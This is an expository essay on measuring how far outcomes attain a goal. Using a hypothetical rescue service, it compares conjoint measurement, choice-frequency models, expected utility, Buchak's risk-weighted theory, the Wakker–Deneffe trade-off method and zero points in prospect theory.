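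The service ranks (0, 30) as high as (25, 0), so evacuating 30 people from the second island makes up for leaving behind 25 on the first. It also ranks (25, 30) as high as (48, 0), (48, 30) as high as (70, 0), (70, 30) as high as (86, 0), and (86, 30) as high as (100, 0). The steps from 0 to 25, 25 to 48, 48 to 70, 70 to 86 and 86 to 100 on the first island are therefore each worth the same 30 people on the second. We found the same marks by comparing steps directly, but this time nobody had to judge that two steps were equal.

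To measure the second island, we use the 25 people from the first as the rod. If (25, 30) is as good as (0, 55), then 0, 30 and 55 are equally spaced too. The values are

- v₁ = 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 for 0, 25, 48, 70, 86 and 100 people from the first island
- v₂ = 0, 1, 2 for 0, 30 and 55 people from the second

and the service ranks pairs by the sum v₁ + v₂.

This method is called additive conjoint measurement. Debreu derived it in *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (1960) from a geometrical result about families of parallel lines. He used the same result to obtain cardinal utility from gambles and from inconsistent choices. R. Duncan Luce and John Tukey independently found an algebraic version in 1964. In a summary quoted in *Fundamental Measurement*, Luce and Tukey contrasted it with methods that combine quantities of a single kind, such as laying rods end to end. Conjoint measurement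 compares pairs formed from two kinds of quantity.

The ranking of pairs must satisfy two main conditions. *Independence* means that if the service prefers one result on the first island to another, it does so whatever happens on the second, and vice versa. *Double cancellation* means that, for any results a, b and c on the first island and x, y and z on the second,

if (a, z) ≿ (c, y) and (c, x) ≿ (b, z), then (a, x) ≿ (b, y)

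where ≿ now means "is at least as good as". To see why this is necessary, suppose that sums of values represent the ranking. The two premises are then

v₁(a) + v₂(z) ≥ v₁(c) + v₂(y)

v₁(c) + v₂(x) ≥ v₁(b) + v₂(z)

If we add them, v₁(c) and v₂(z) appear on both sides and cancel, which leaves the conclusion. For example, the service finds (25, 30) as good as (48, 0). If it also finds (48, 55) as good as (70, 30), it must find (25, 55) as good as (70, 0). With the values above, both of these pairs total 3. If the service doesn't find them equally good, no values for the two islands can represent its ranking as a sum.

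Luce and Suppes, in *Representational Measurement Theory*, state the condition for ties, which they call the Thomsen condition. They explain that independence alone is too weak because it only prevents certain curves from crossing, and we can't always straighten such curves into parallel lines. They also require an Archimedean condition and a sufficiently dense set of outcomes. With three or more components, a stronger form of independence implies the Thomsen condition. *Unique finite conjoint measurement* examines when the values are still unique if every component has only finitely many levels.

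The two components share a unit but have separate zeros. If we add 10 to every v₁ and subtract 3 from every v₂, each pair's total rises by 7 and the ranking stays the same, so the ranking can't fix either zero. Doubling v₁ while leaving v₂ alone does change the ranking. The pairs (70, 0) and (48, 30), which tied at 3, would then total 6 and 5, but the service judges them equally good. The exchanges between the islands therefore fix one unit relative to the other.

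The unit depends on the assumption that the components' contributions add. Luce and Suppes give an example from physics. We can use a balance to rank lumps of different volumes and materials by mass. Mass is volume times density, so the logarithm of mass is the sum of the logarithms of volume and density, and the ranking satisfies all the conditions. Conjoint measurement then treats the step from one litre to two as equal to the step from two litres to four, since either one makes up for the same change of material. Physicists know that the second step adds twice as much volume because they can also put volumes together. The service's ranking of pairs doesn't show whether contributions add or multiply either, so the service needs some other reason to think that they add.

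### Reading a unit from mistakes and wavering

People sometimes answer the same question differently, and they do so more often when the options are close together. In 1860 the physicist and psychologist Gustav Fechner used this inconsistency to measure sensation. His unit was the just noticeable difference, which is the increase in a stimulus that people detect at a fixed success rate, say 75%. If that increase is always 10% of the stimulus, then intensities of 100, 110 and 121 are one unit apart, and sensation grows with the logarithm of the stimulus.

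Caldini describes how the economist Francis Edgeworth applied Fechner's approach to pleasure. Edgeworth's unit was the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can perceive, and he hoped to use it to compare different people's happiness. Both men assumed that every just noticeable difference is the same size, but Luce and Suppes point out that Fechner offered no evidence that a series of them forms a standard sequence.

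The assumption is especially doubtful for goals, because it is possible to notice a difference between two outcomes without noticing a difference in how good they are. The service can always tell 99 people from 100 by counting them, but the count doesn't show how much the last person contributes to its goal.

In a related model, a person prefers one option to another only if its value is higher by more than a threshold δ. If three options have the values 0, 0.7 and 1.4, and δ is 1, she prefers the third to the first but has no preference between the second and either of the others. The threshold can serve as a unit if it is the same everywhere on the scale, but Gerasimou notes that the resulting values are less tightly fixed than on an interval measure.

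In 1927 the psychologist L. L. Thurstone modelled the noise as a random error in how a person perceives an option's value each time she considers it. In his model, the errors follow a normal distribution, and she chooses whichever option seems better at that moment. Suppose members of the service's staff, deciding quickly, choose D over C 69% of the time and C over B 84% of the time. If the noise has the same spread in both comparisons, D exceeds C by 0.5 of that spread and C exceeds B by 1.0, so the step from B to C is twice as large as the step from C to D. The step from B to D should then be 1.5 spreads, so the model predicts that the staff will choose D over B about 93% of the time.

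The result depends on the noise being equal in both comparisons. If the noise in comparing B with C had half the spread of the noise in comparing C with D, the same percentages would mean the two steps were equal. Luce and Suppes report evidence that noise varies with the situation. When people identified which of seven signals they had received, the estimated spread for a signal was about three times as large as when there were two.

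Debreu's version drops the normal distribution and assumes that how often a person chooses one option over another depends only on the difference between the options' values, and increases with it. Leonard Savage gave a counterexample in a letter to Luce. A boy wavers between a pony and a plain bicycle, slightly preferring the pony, and between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly preferring the bicycle. But he always chooses the better bicycle over the plain one. If the first two preferences each win 55% of the time, Thurstone's model with equal noise predicts that he will do so only about 60% of the time. The bicycles are easy to compare because they are alike, so how consistently he chooses between them doesn't measure the difference between their values.

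The method also fails when people never waver. In an example Gerasimou adapts from Davidson and Marschak (1959), anyone would always choose $5 over nothing, and $5,000 over nothing. Both frequencies are 100%, so the model gives $5 and $5,000 the same value. The service would also always choose B over A and D over A, so its choice frequencies can't measure how much better B and D are than A. Researchers can avoid this by using only options that people sometimes waver between, but the steps that matter most to a goal are often the ones nobody wavers about.

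Baccelli and Mongin add that these models are meant for people who lack a settled ranking or make mistakes in acting on one, and that it is odd to credit such people with an exact ordering of differences. This objection goes too far when the choices are mistakes, since a person may have a definite goal and still misjudge close cases. But we would need independent evidence that her mistakes depend only on how close the values are. Gerasimou finds it more promising to combine choice frequencies with other data, such as how long people take to decide.

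### May we add and multiply the results?

Jonathan Barzilai claims that the scales of classical measurement theory do not justify addition and multiplication. He objects that the theory classifies scales by which relabellings they allow, without showing that the things measured have a structure to which these operations apply. In his view, outcomes on an interval scale should be treated like points on a line, where we can compare the distances between points but adding one point to another makes no sense.

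He is right about adding the values of outcomes. Whether the values of B and C add up to more than the value of D depends on where we put the zero, as it does with the temperatures of different days. The difference axioms give no meaning to such a sum, or to the product of two outcomes' values.

The axioms give a meaning to adding steps. The step from A to B followed by the step from B to D is the step from A to D, which is 3 + 2 = 5 on the service's ruler. If two steps don't meet, solvability lets us look for a copy of one that starts where the other ends. Concatenation ensures that replacing steps with equal ones doesn't change the size of the whole. Multiplying a step by a number also has a meaning, since "three times as large" means that three copies of the unit fit end to end. Barzilai's objection therefore fails for differences and their ratios if the axioms hold, but it still applies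 to anyone who calls a scale "interval" without checking them.

It doesn't rule out averages either, since the average of A's and D's values is A's value plus half the step from A to D.

Baccelli and Mongin point out that the values from a ranking of steps, like von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, are only relatively cardinal. If we replace the marks 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 with 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, we can represent the same ranking of steps by comparing ratios instead of differences. Joining two steps then means multiplying their ratios. AB is still three equal steps and BD two, because the count doesn't depend on how we number the marks. By using differences, we decide that three equal steps end to end count as three times one step. We make the same decision about length when we lay rods end to end, and it is just as natural here if equal steps contribute equally to the goal.

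The decision matters when we take averages. The average for A and D is 2.5 with the original marks and 16.5 with the new marks, which is slightly above the new mark for 86 people evacuated. The ranking of steps does not cover gambles, so the axioms do not imply that an even chance of A or D is worth either amount to the service. The service gave B the value 0.6 when it compared steps and 0.75 when it compared gambles. It can give both sets of answers without violating either set of axioms.

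## Do numbers derived from gambles measure attainment of the goal?

A measure of how far the rescue service attains its goal should assign one number to evacuating 70 people. Comparing steps gives 0.6 and comparing gambles gives 0.75, so at least one of these numbers measures something other than attainment.

### Three planners with the same answer

Suppose Nora, Pia and Ruth plan rescues. Each finds B as good as a gamble with a 75% chance of D and a 25% chance of A, and C as good as a gamble with a 90% chance of D and a 10% chance of A. For all three, A has the value 0 and D has the value 1.

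Nora ranks gambles by the expected value of their outcomes. Pia uses Buchak's risk-weighted formula with R(p) = p², so B is worth only 0.5625 to her. Ruth assigns the outcomes the same values as Pia but gives probabilities their ordinary weight. She is cautious because she averages the square roots of the values, the rule paired with the squared utilities earlier.

| Planner | Value of B | Value of C | What she averages | Chance of D, otherwise B, that she finds as good as C |
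|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nora | 0.75 | 0.9 | values | 0.6 |
| Pia | 0.5625 | 0.81 | values, with weights from R(p) = p² | about 0.75 |
| Ruth | 0.5625 | 0.81 | square roots of values | 0.6 |

A question about C, B and D distinguishes Pia from Nora and Ruth. Nora and Ruth disagree about how far B attains the goal, but no question about gambles can distinguish them, because expected utility with the values 0, 0.75, 0.9 and 1 describes the choices of both.

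This matters only when someone other than the planner uses her numbers. Suppose a minister who weights probabilities as Pia does asks Ruth how far B attains the goal. He must choose between B and an 80% chance of D, and the gamble is worth 0.8² = 0.64 to him. If Ruth gives him her own value for B, 0.5625, he takes the gamble. If she gives him 0.75, the figure derived from her choices, he takes B, because he has counted caution twice, once in Ruth's figure and once in his own weights.

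### Two notions of measurable utility

The economists who first wrote about diminishing marginal utility, such as Jevons and Marshall, were thinking about how much good a further loaf does, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utility from preferences between gambles. Daniel Ellsberg named this contrast in the title of his 1954 article, "Classic and Current Notions of 'Measurable Utility'". The two notions rest on different procedures, which need not yield the same numbers. According to *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference* (Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker, 2007), economists came to agree that the newer measure is cardinal in the mathematical sense but is not the older index of goodness.

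Tarsney draws a related distinction between two versions of the advice to maximise expected value. In the first, outcomes have values on an interval measure before we say anything about risk, so the advice is a further claim that may be false. In the second, the values come from preferences between gambles, so anyone who satisfies the axioms maximises expected value by construction. Ruth satisfies the axioms, so she follows the second version, but she doesn't follow the first because she would give up some expected attainment to avoid risk.

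In the 1970s the economists Amartya Sen and John Harsanyi argued over whether von Neumann–Morgenstern utility measures a person's welfare. Greaves recounts the exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. Harsanyi used these utilities as measures of welfare. Sen accepted that they help to predict choices under uncertainty but denied that anyone discussing welfare must use them. Any increasing function of them ranks the outcomes equally well. They are special only because we can rank gambles by averaging them, and Sen saw no reason why a measure of welfare must have that property. In an imaginary dialogue he wrote, one character asks what other numbers could mean, and the other replies that they reflect his views of "welfare levels and gaps", which he knows by introspection.

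Harsanyi replied that anyone who accepts the axioms will use von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities to evaluate every policy, and that refusing to call them welfare would be a "rather elaborate and cumbersome camouflage operation". This is a fair challenge to Sen, because a measure that never affects a decision would be useless. But the minister's decision did depend on whether Ruth told him how far B attained her goal or what B's gambles implied.

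### Can we combine outcomes by mixing them?

The philosopher John Broome gave Harsanyi a stronger argument. We measure length partly by laying rods end to end, and Broome thought that gambles provide a comparable operation, since we can mix any two options by giving each a probability. According to an earlier version of *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Broome holds that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory is cardinal because it includes this mixing operation as well as a ranking of gambles.

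If he is right, we can't replace utilities with their squares or square roots as freely as Sen supposed, because an even mixture of A and D would be halfway between them by definition, just as two equal rods laid end to end are twice as long as one.

In the published article, Weymark (2005) concedes that he and Sen had overlooked this feature of expected utility theory. He credits the proposal to Broome and Mathias Risse but concludes that it is not a "normatively compelling justification" for cardinal utility. Sen's objection still applies when the theory includes mixing, as Ruth's case shows. She mixes A and D with the same probabilities as Nora, but she finds the mixture as good as an outcome a quarter of the way from A to D. Mixing combines chances. We can conclude that it also combines attainment only if we already assume that a half chance of D contributes half of D's value, which Ruth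 denies.

The comparison with rods is also weaker than it looks, because the length of two rods laid end to end is the sum of their lengths, whereas an even chance of A or D never leaves half of the goal attained. According to Weymark, Broome also proposed adding comparisons of strength of preference to the axioms. That would help, but such comparisons can supply a unit without gambles, as the service's ruler did.

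### Greaves's doubt about the question

Greaves defends Harsanyi by questioning whether there is any definite quantity that his numbers fail to measure. In one of her examples, a team has to carry cubic packages through doorways, and someone asks whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or twice the volume. Everybody agrees which packages are bigger, but the way people talk about size doesn't settle which of these meanings is correct.

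She argues that the word "well-being" was similarly indefinite before decision theory. People used it to say which lives were better and sometimes to compare improvements, but not precisely enough to fix one interval measure. If so, Harsanyi made a vague word precise by choosing the scale derived from gambles, and he wasn't mistaken about what the word meant. Physicists faced a similar choice after relativity, when Newton's word "mass" could mean either rest mass or relativistic mass, and a physicist who chose one of them wasn't mistaken about what Newton meant.

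To support this, Greaves looks for other ways of fixing a scale. If happiness comes in discrete states, we could count the states between two levels. If it depends on how fast certain neurons fire, we could use their firing rate. She points out that neither scale need measure how much a change matters. People might judge two changes equally large even if the one near the top of the scale spans far more states than the one near the bottom. We could also add up the contributions of components such as health and education, much as the service did with its two islands. This requires each component's contribution to be independent of the others, which she finds implausible for health and education. Utilities derived from gambles have an advantage over these scales, because a person who accepts a larger risk for one improvement than for another shows that it matters more to her.

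Greaves thinks a concept can have content without being measurable. For example, "force" and "mass" are meaningful in Newton's mechanics, although no separate measuring procedure defines either. But she denies that a concept has content whenever someone claims to grasp it by introspection. A person may sincerely wonder whether the prime minister's house is "blorg", but if nobody has given the word a meaning, the question has no answer. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" either meant something that agrees with the gambling scale or was indefinite between that and other scales. She finds each of these more plausible than that it definitely meant something else.

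Her argument is strongest where nobody can compare steps except by asking what odds they would accept. There, the gambling scale is a sensible convention, and asking whether it is correct achieves little. But Greaves herself considers it a platitude that $100 improves someone's life more if they are very poor than if they are comfortable, which is a comparison of steps that doesn't mention odds. She also accepts that such comparisons fix an interval measure if there are enough outcomes. The service made comparisons of this kind, and we could test them for consistency. For the service, then, "how far B attains the goal" has a meaning independent of gambles, and the gambling scale may not match it.

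### Removing the attitude to risk from utility

Ruth's utilities combine how far an outcome attains the goal with her dislike of risk in attainment. Dietrich (2022), in *Welfare vs. Utility*, tries to separate such influences without asking anyone to compare steps. He begins with a utility curve for wealth that rises ever more slowly, and gives four explanations of it:

- Each dollar adds the same welfare, and the person dislikes risk in welfare.
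- Each dollar adds less welfare than the last, and the person is neutral to risk in welfare.
- Each dollar adds slightly less than the last, and the person slightly dislikes risk in welfare.
- Each dollar adds more than the last, but the person dislikes risk in welfare so strongly that the utility curve still flattens.

All four fit the same choices. Harsanyi equates utility with welfare, which amounts to assuming that people are neutral to risk in welfare, an assumption that goes back to Bernoulli. Dietrich replaces it with the weaker assumption that a person's attitude to risk in welfare is constant. This means that if every possible result of a gamble improves by the same amount of welfare, the sure result that is as good as the gamble improves by that amount too. For example, if an even chance of welfare 1 or 2 is as good as 1.4 for certain, an even chance of 2 or 3 must be as good as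 2.4 for certain.

Nora satisfies this condition, but Ruth doesn't. Ruth finds an even chance of 0 or 0.5 as good as 0.125 for certain. If we add 0.5 to both results, she should find the gamble as good as 0.625 for certain, but she finds it as good as about 0.73. She is more cautious near the bottom of the scale than near the top.

When a person satisfies the expected utility axioms and has a constant attitude, utility is either a linear or an exponential function of welfare. If both run from 0 to 1, with W for welfare and u for utility, the exponential form is

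u = (1 − e^(−kW)) / (1 − e^(−k))

where k is positive for someone who dislikes risk in welfare and negative for someone who likes it. As k approaches 0, u approaches W, which is Bernoulli's neutral case. If B has the utility 0.75, its welfare is about 0.64 when k is 1, about 0.52 when k is 2 and about 0.83 when k is −1. Besides the unit and the zero, then, we have to fix k, and the same ranking of gambles fits every value of it.

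One direct comparison of steps could determine k. B was at 0.6 on the service's ruler, which matches its utility of 0.75 if k is about 1.36. With this k, C's utility of 0.9 implies a welfare of about 0.81, but C was at 0.85 on the ruler. So either the service's attitude to risk isn't constant or some of its answers contain errors.

Dietrich's approach shows that someone can accept only evidence from gambles without treating the utilities as measures of value. That evidence doesn't favour Bernoulli's neutrality over a constant dislike of risk. The assumption that the attitude to risk is constant needs its own defence, since a service could reasonably be most cautious, as Ruth is, when it risks leaving everybody behind. Dietrich later derives constancy from two principles: that preferences should be consistent over time and that they should depend on differences in welfare. Anyone who shares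 Ruth's attitude must reject one of these principles or another of his assumptions.

### Value, belief and attitude to risk

In Buchak's theory, a chooser settles three things: how much she values each outcome, how likely she thinks each event is, and how much weight she gives to a chance of doing better than the minimum. The third is her attitude to risk, which Buchak describes as a way of structuring the pursuit of one's aims. It is neither a belief, since a cautious person need not expect things to go badly, nor a desire for an outcome that involves less risk. Two people may agree on the value of every outcome and the probability of every event, and still disagree about whether a secure moderate result serves their aims better than a chance of an excellent one.

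Pia is such a person, so expected utility theory wrongly gives B the value 0.75 for her. Buchak uses a theorem by Matthew Rabin to show that such errors can be large. Suppose a person would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, no matter how rich they were. To explain this by expected utility with a curve that never bends upwards, we must assume that the value of an extra dollar falls by at least an eleventh with every additional $210 of wealth. At that rate, there is a limit to how much value any gain can add, however large the gain. Rabin showed that, under these assumptions, the person must also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum.

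Hardly anyone is that cautious. A person who values each dollar equally and has R(1/2) = 0.45 behaves more plausibly. She refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, because the $210 difference between the results counts for only 0.45 × $210 = $94.50, less than the $100 she might lose. But she accepts an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $1,250, because 0.45 × $2,250 = $1,012.50, more than the $1,000 she might lose. Rabin's result shows that we can't read values from small bets by assuming expected utility. It doesn't count against someone like Nora, who satisfies expected utility and wouldn't refuse such bets at every level of wealth.

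Buchak's theory still lets us learn values from choices, but it restricts which choices we can use. Imagine a coin flip in which one prize depends on heads and the other on tails. A person is indifferent within each of the first three pairs below:

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Preference |
|---|---|---|
| heads $10, tails $150 | heads $0, tails $170 | indifferent |
| heads $110, tails $150 | heads $100, tails $170 | indifferent |
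| heads $10, tails $50 | heads $0, tails $70 | indifferent |
| heads $110, tails $50 | heads $100, tails $70 | prefers option 2 |

In the first two pairs, raising the heads prize by $10 makes up for the same loss on tails. This suggests that the step from $0 to $10 is as large as the step from $100 to $110. The last two pairs seem to contradict this, since the step from $0 to $10 makes up for losing $20 on tails but the step from $100 to $110 doesn't.

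The contradiction disappears if she values each dollar equally and has R(1/2) = 1/3. The worse prize then has a weight of 2/3 and the better prize 1/3. In the first three pairs heads is the worse result, so $10 there makes up for $20 on tails. In the last pair tails is the worse result, so the $20 counts for more, even though she still values each dollar equally. Buchak therefore accepts trade-offs as evidence of equal steps only when the events have the same order from worse to better in every gamble involved.

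Another of Buchak's axioms rules out the possibility that the person is just being pessimistic, thinking heads more likely whenever heads would be bad for her. If she would rather have the better of two prizes depend on one event than on another, she must have that preference whatever the prizes are. If a person's preferences satisfy all the axioms, they determine a single set of probabilities, a single risk function, and values that are unique except for the choice of unit and zero.

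### Can redescribed outcomes save expected utility?

Richard Pettigrew has replied to Buchak that expected utility theory can accommodate all the preferences her theory allows. If a person cares about the risk she took to reach an outcome, a full description of the outcome should mention that risk. "Everybody evacuated after a 25% risk of losing everybody" is then a different outcome from "everybody evacuated safely", and may have a different value.

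This works for Pia. Suppose she values a full evacuation at p if she reached it by a gamble with probability p of success, and values A at 0 as before. The gamble's expected utility is then p × p = p², the same value Buchak's formula gives. At p = 0.75, for example, it is 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625. We can also do this for more complicated gambles, but they need more adjustments.

The reply has some appeal, because decision theorists have always allowed outcomes to include whatever matters to the chooser, and some people think a reckless success is worse than a safe one. If a service holds this view, getting people off the island is only part of its goal, and a measure of that goal should record the risks it took. Pettigrew's description is accurate in such a case.

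But suppose the service considers its goal fully attained once everybody is safe, however lucky it was. The figure of 0.75 for a full evacuation then combines the full value of D with the service's caution about the gamble that led there, so it doesn't measure attainment. Redescription also makes the theory harder to test. Each new outcome belongs to one gamble, since nobody can have "everybody evacuated after a 25% risk" for certain. If we may choose its value to fit that gamble, no answer about C, B and D could conflict with expected utility, and we could no longer use those answers to check whether the values were right.

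### Finding equal steps without knowing R

*Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (Wakker and Deneffe, 1996) proposes a way round this problem. Its trade-off method finds equally spaced outcomes from choices between gambles, without requiring any information about R or even numerical probabilities.

Suppose the service must choose between two plans before it knows whether tomorrow will be foggy. The first evacuates everybody and their animals on a clear day (outcome E), but nobody in fog. The second evacuates everybody but no animals on a clear day, and x people in fog. We ask what x would make the plans equally good, and the service says 25. We then change the first plan so that it evacuates 25 people in fog and ask again, and the service says 48. Its answers to further questions of this kind are 70, 86 and 100.

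| Question | First plan in fog | First plan if clear | Second plan in fog | Second plan if clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | E | 25 | D |
| 2 | 25 | E | 48 | D |
| 3 | 48 | E | 70 | D |
| 4 | 70 | E | 86 | D |
| 5 | 86 | E | 100 | D |

Let w be the weight that the service gives to the result on a clear day. Under expected utility, w is the probability of clear weather. Under Buchak's rule, it is R of that probability, because the clear-day result is never worse than the result in fog. Write u(n) for the value of evacuating n people. The first answer means that

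(1 − w)u(0) + w·u(E) = (1 − w)u(25) + w·u(D)

and therefore

(1 − w)(u(25) − u(0)) = w(u(E) − u(D))

In the same way, the second answer gives

(1 − w)(u(48) − u(25)) = w(u(E) − u(D))

The right-hand sides are identical, so as long as w is less than 1, dividing both equations by 1 − w shows that the step from 0 to 25 is as large as the step from 25 to 48. The later answers add further equal steps. We don't need to know w, provided it stays the same. The method is a form of the conjoint measurement that the service used for its two islands, with kinds of weather in place of islands.

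The weight stays the same only if the order of the results does. Suppose fog and clear weather are equally likely and R(p) = p². While the clear-day result is the better one, its weight is 0.25, so each step in fog is a third as large as the step from D to E. If the result in fog were better, the clear-day weight would be 0.75, and each step in fog would be three times as large as the step from D to E. If we let the order change, we would therefore treat two steps as equal although one was nine times as large as the other. In Wakker and Deneffe's own version, the sequence lies above the two reference outcomes instead of below them, which also keeps the order fixed.

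We can use the resulting scale to find R. On this scale, B has the value 0.6. If the service also finds B as good as a 75% chance of D, then R(0.75) = 0.6. If smaller steps put C at 0.85, its earlier answer about C gives R(0.9) = 0.85. We can then check both figures by asking which chance q of D, with B otherwise, is as good as C. According to the formula,

0.6 + 0.4 × R(q) = 0.85

so R(q) must be 0.625, and q must lie between 0.75 and 0.9. If the service says 0.6 instead, its answers conflict, because R(0.6) would be higher than R(0.75).

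The method gives B a value of 0.75 for Nora and 0.5625 for Pia, which are their true values. It also gives 0.75 for Ruth, which is not her true value. She averages square roots, so the method finds outcomes whose square roots are equally spaced. It removes an attitude to risk that works through the weights, but not one that transforms the values. Dietrich notes that Wakker and others avoid this difficulty by holding that the attitude to risk affects only the weights. If they are right, nobody is like Ruth, and the trade-off scale measures value. If a person can be both like Pia and like Ruth, the method removes the effect on the weights but leaves the effect on the values.

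Wakker and Deneffe acknowledge that the method takes more questions than the usual methods and uses more complicated gambles. Errors also accumulate, as they do with the service's ruler. The method's advantage is that the service can describe the weather as it likes. It can even say that clear weather will "probably" follow, provided that the word carries the same weight in every question.

### Experiments that compare the scales

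Wakker and Deneffe tested their method in two experiments, one about length of life and one about money. The 54 participants in the first were 15 doctoral students of economics, 15 psychology undergraduates and 24 medical residents. They imagined having symptoms that could come from either of two diseases and having to choose at once between two operations. Their survival time depended on the operation and the disease. They first answered trade-off questions, then named sure outcomes they considered as good as given gambles, and finally named the odds that would make a gamble as good as a sure outcome.

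Participants in Wakker and Deneffe's study were more averse to risk with years of life than with money. If we assumed expected utility, we would conclude that additional years lose their value faster than additional money does. But the utility curves measured with the trade-off method were similar for both. Wakker and Deneffe attribute the extra caution about life to larger departures from expected utility. People's choices between gambles can therefore suggest that they value outcomes differently when they only treat the risks differently.

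These experiments compared different ways of deriving values from choices. Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker added a scale derived from no choices at all. They measured the utility of money in four ways:

- by the trade-off method;
- by asking people to judge the strength of their preferences for some amounts over others;
- by finding the sure amount as good as a gamble with a 1/3 chance of the better prize;
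- by doing the same with a 2/3 chance of the better prize.

They chose the two probabilities because earlier studies had found that people give a 1/3 chance about its proper weight and underweight a 2/3 chance more than any other. Suppose someone gives a 2/3 chance a weight of only 0.5. If she finds a sure amount as good as a 2/3 chance of a prize and nothing otherwise, that amount is worth half as much to her as the prize. Under expected utility, it would be worth two thirds as much. So if we assume expected utility, the 1/3 questions should still give nearly correct values, but the 2/3 questions should not.

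Abdellaoui and colleagues found this. When they assumed expected utility, the first three measurements did not differ significantly from one another, but the 2/3 questions gave clearly different values. They then analysed the data with prospect theory, which uses the same formula as Buchak's for gambles with two gains, but to describe how people choose. This correction left the first three measurements unchanged and brought the values from the 2/3 questions into line with them.

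The agreement among the other three measurements would have meant little if the experiment had been too imprecise to detect any difference. The 2/3 questions showed that it could detect differences at least as large as the error that expected utility introduces. People might also have answered the trade-off questions by matching steps without really choosing between gambles. The 1/3 questions make this less likely, because they have a different form but led to the same scale.

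Abdellaoui and colleagues report that an earlier study, Stalmeier and Bezembinder (1999), used health instead of money, describing outcomes by the share of time a person suffers from migraine. Judgements of strength of preference gave similar scales to choices between sure outcomes and gambles when the choices were analysed with prospect theory. Research from before the 1990s often found that scales from gambles differed from direct judgements, but most of it assumed expected utility. Under that assumption, different ways of deriving utilities from gambles also disagreed with one another by about as much.

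These findings are evidence against the view that many people are like Ruth. If dislike of risk in attainment added curvature to people's utilities, scales from gambles should have differed from direct judgements even after correcting for the weights. But the evidence is limited, because an experiment that finds no systematic difference may still miss small differences, or opposite ones that cancel out across a group. Both scales may also be nearly straight over a modest range of money, which would leave little room for them to differ.

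The agreement found for money and migraine also might not hold for a goal whose worst outcome is a disaster. A planner might become much more cautious near A, and that caution would appear only in choices that include A. The service can check for this by using the trade-off method on the part of its scale between 0 and 70 people and comparing the marks with its direct judgements of the same steps.

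## When does a goal measure need a meaningful zero, and what can supply one?

The rescue service set the value of A (nobody evacuated) to 0 only for convenience. If each plan's weights add up to 1, moving the zero adds the same amount to every plan's total, so it can't change which plan wins. In some other calculations, moving the zero can change the result.

### Three calculations that depend on the zero

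Suppose we measure how far an option attains each of two goals and multiply the results, which favours options that do reasonably well on both. An option with attainments of 2 and 3 has a product of 6 and beats an option with 1 and 5. If the numbers come from interval measures, we may add 2 to all of them. The products are then 4 × 5 = 20 and 3 × 7 = 21, so the second option wins. In general,

(x + k)(y + k) = xy + (x + y)k + k²

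so the option with the larger sum benefits more from a shift upwards. Here the two options tie at k = 1, and the second wins for every larger k.

The choice of zero can change which of two sums is larger when they have different numbers of terms. One goal attained at level 5 ranks above two goals attained at levels 3 and 1, which sum to 4. If we move the zero so that every level rises by 2, the single goal has 7 and the pair has 8, because the pair gets the increase twice. The same problem arises when we add up yearly values for plans of different lengths.

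The third case is a rule that gives losses extra weight. Suppose losses count double, and compare a sure 0 with an even chance of +150 or −100. The gamble is worth 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 200 = −25, so the sure option wins. If we add 100 to every outcome, the sure option is worth 100 and the gamble, which now yields 250 or 0, is worth 125, so the gamble wins.

| Rule | Values before the shift | Values after the shift | Amount added to each number |
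|---|---|---|---|
| product of two attainments | 6 beats 5 | 20 loses to 21 | 2 |
| sum over one or two goals | 5 beats 4 | 7 loses to 8 | 2 |
| expected value with losses doubled | 0 beats −25 | 100 loses to 125 | 100 |

The last two reversals have a common cause. If an option's weights add up to W, adding k to each of its numbers raises its total by kW, so the shift is sure to preserve the ranking only if W is the same for all options. The weights add up to 1 for one goal and 2 for two goals. In the gamble, moving the zero also changes the weights. They add up to 1.5 before the shift, because the loss counts double, and to 1 afterwards, because that outcome no longer counts as a loss.

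A zero may matter even in a gamble without losses, if the rule transforms the values before averaging them. Ruth, the planner who averages square roots, gives B a value of 0.5625. She prefers B to a 70% chance of D, with A otherwise, because the square root of B's value is 0.75 and the gamble's average is only 0.7. If we add 1 to every value and still average square roots, B scores 1.25 and the gamble about 1.29, so the preference reverses. We therefore can't describe Ruth's rule without knowing the zero of the scale she applies it to.

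Claims such as "C is twice as good as B" and percentages also need a zero. Saying that B attains 75% of the goal compares the distance from zero to B with the distance from zero to full attainment.

Any of these uses requires a reason to put the zero in a particular place. We discover a zero if the goal, or some fact about the chooser, determines where it is, and stipulate one if we could have put it elsewhere without misdescribing anything.

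### Gains and losses from the status quo

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) assigned values to gains and losses instead of to a person's final wealth. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) introduced the version now called cumulative prospect theory. One neutral outcome has the value 0, and every other outcome is a gain or a loss. The value function flattens with distance from zero in both directions and is steeper for losses than for gains.

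Gains and losses also have separate risk functions. When a gamble involves only gains or only losses, its weights add up to 1. When it involves both, they may add up to more or less than 1, so adding a constant to every value can change how the gamble compares with others. The theory's value function is therefore a ratio measure.

To estimate these functions, Tversky and Kahneman asked 25 graduate students to choose between gambles. In one set of questions, the students said how large a gain would make an even chance of winning or losing acceptable. The median answer was $61 for a possible loss of $25, $202 for a loss of $100 and $280 for a loss of $150. Counting losses double is thus a fair approximation to their answers.

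Another set of questions tested whether zero mattered. The students first compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some amount x. The median x that made the gambles equally attractive was $112. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to each of the three fixed amounts, so that no outcome was a loss. If the students had ignored the difference between gains and losses and valued each dollar equally, x would have risen by $70 to $182, but the median was only $149. The students wanted an extra $62 on the better outcome to make up for $30 less on the worse one when losses were possible, but only an extra $29 when they were not.

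This experiment shifted amounts of money, not values, so a curved utility function could also explain the change in answers, but only if it curved very sharply within a range of $70. That is implausible for people who think about their total wealth. As Tversky and Kahneman point out, the risk-weighted formula without a reference point doesn't explain the change any better. If each dollar has the same value, the formula predicts the same trade-off before and after the shift.

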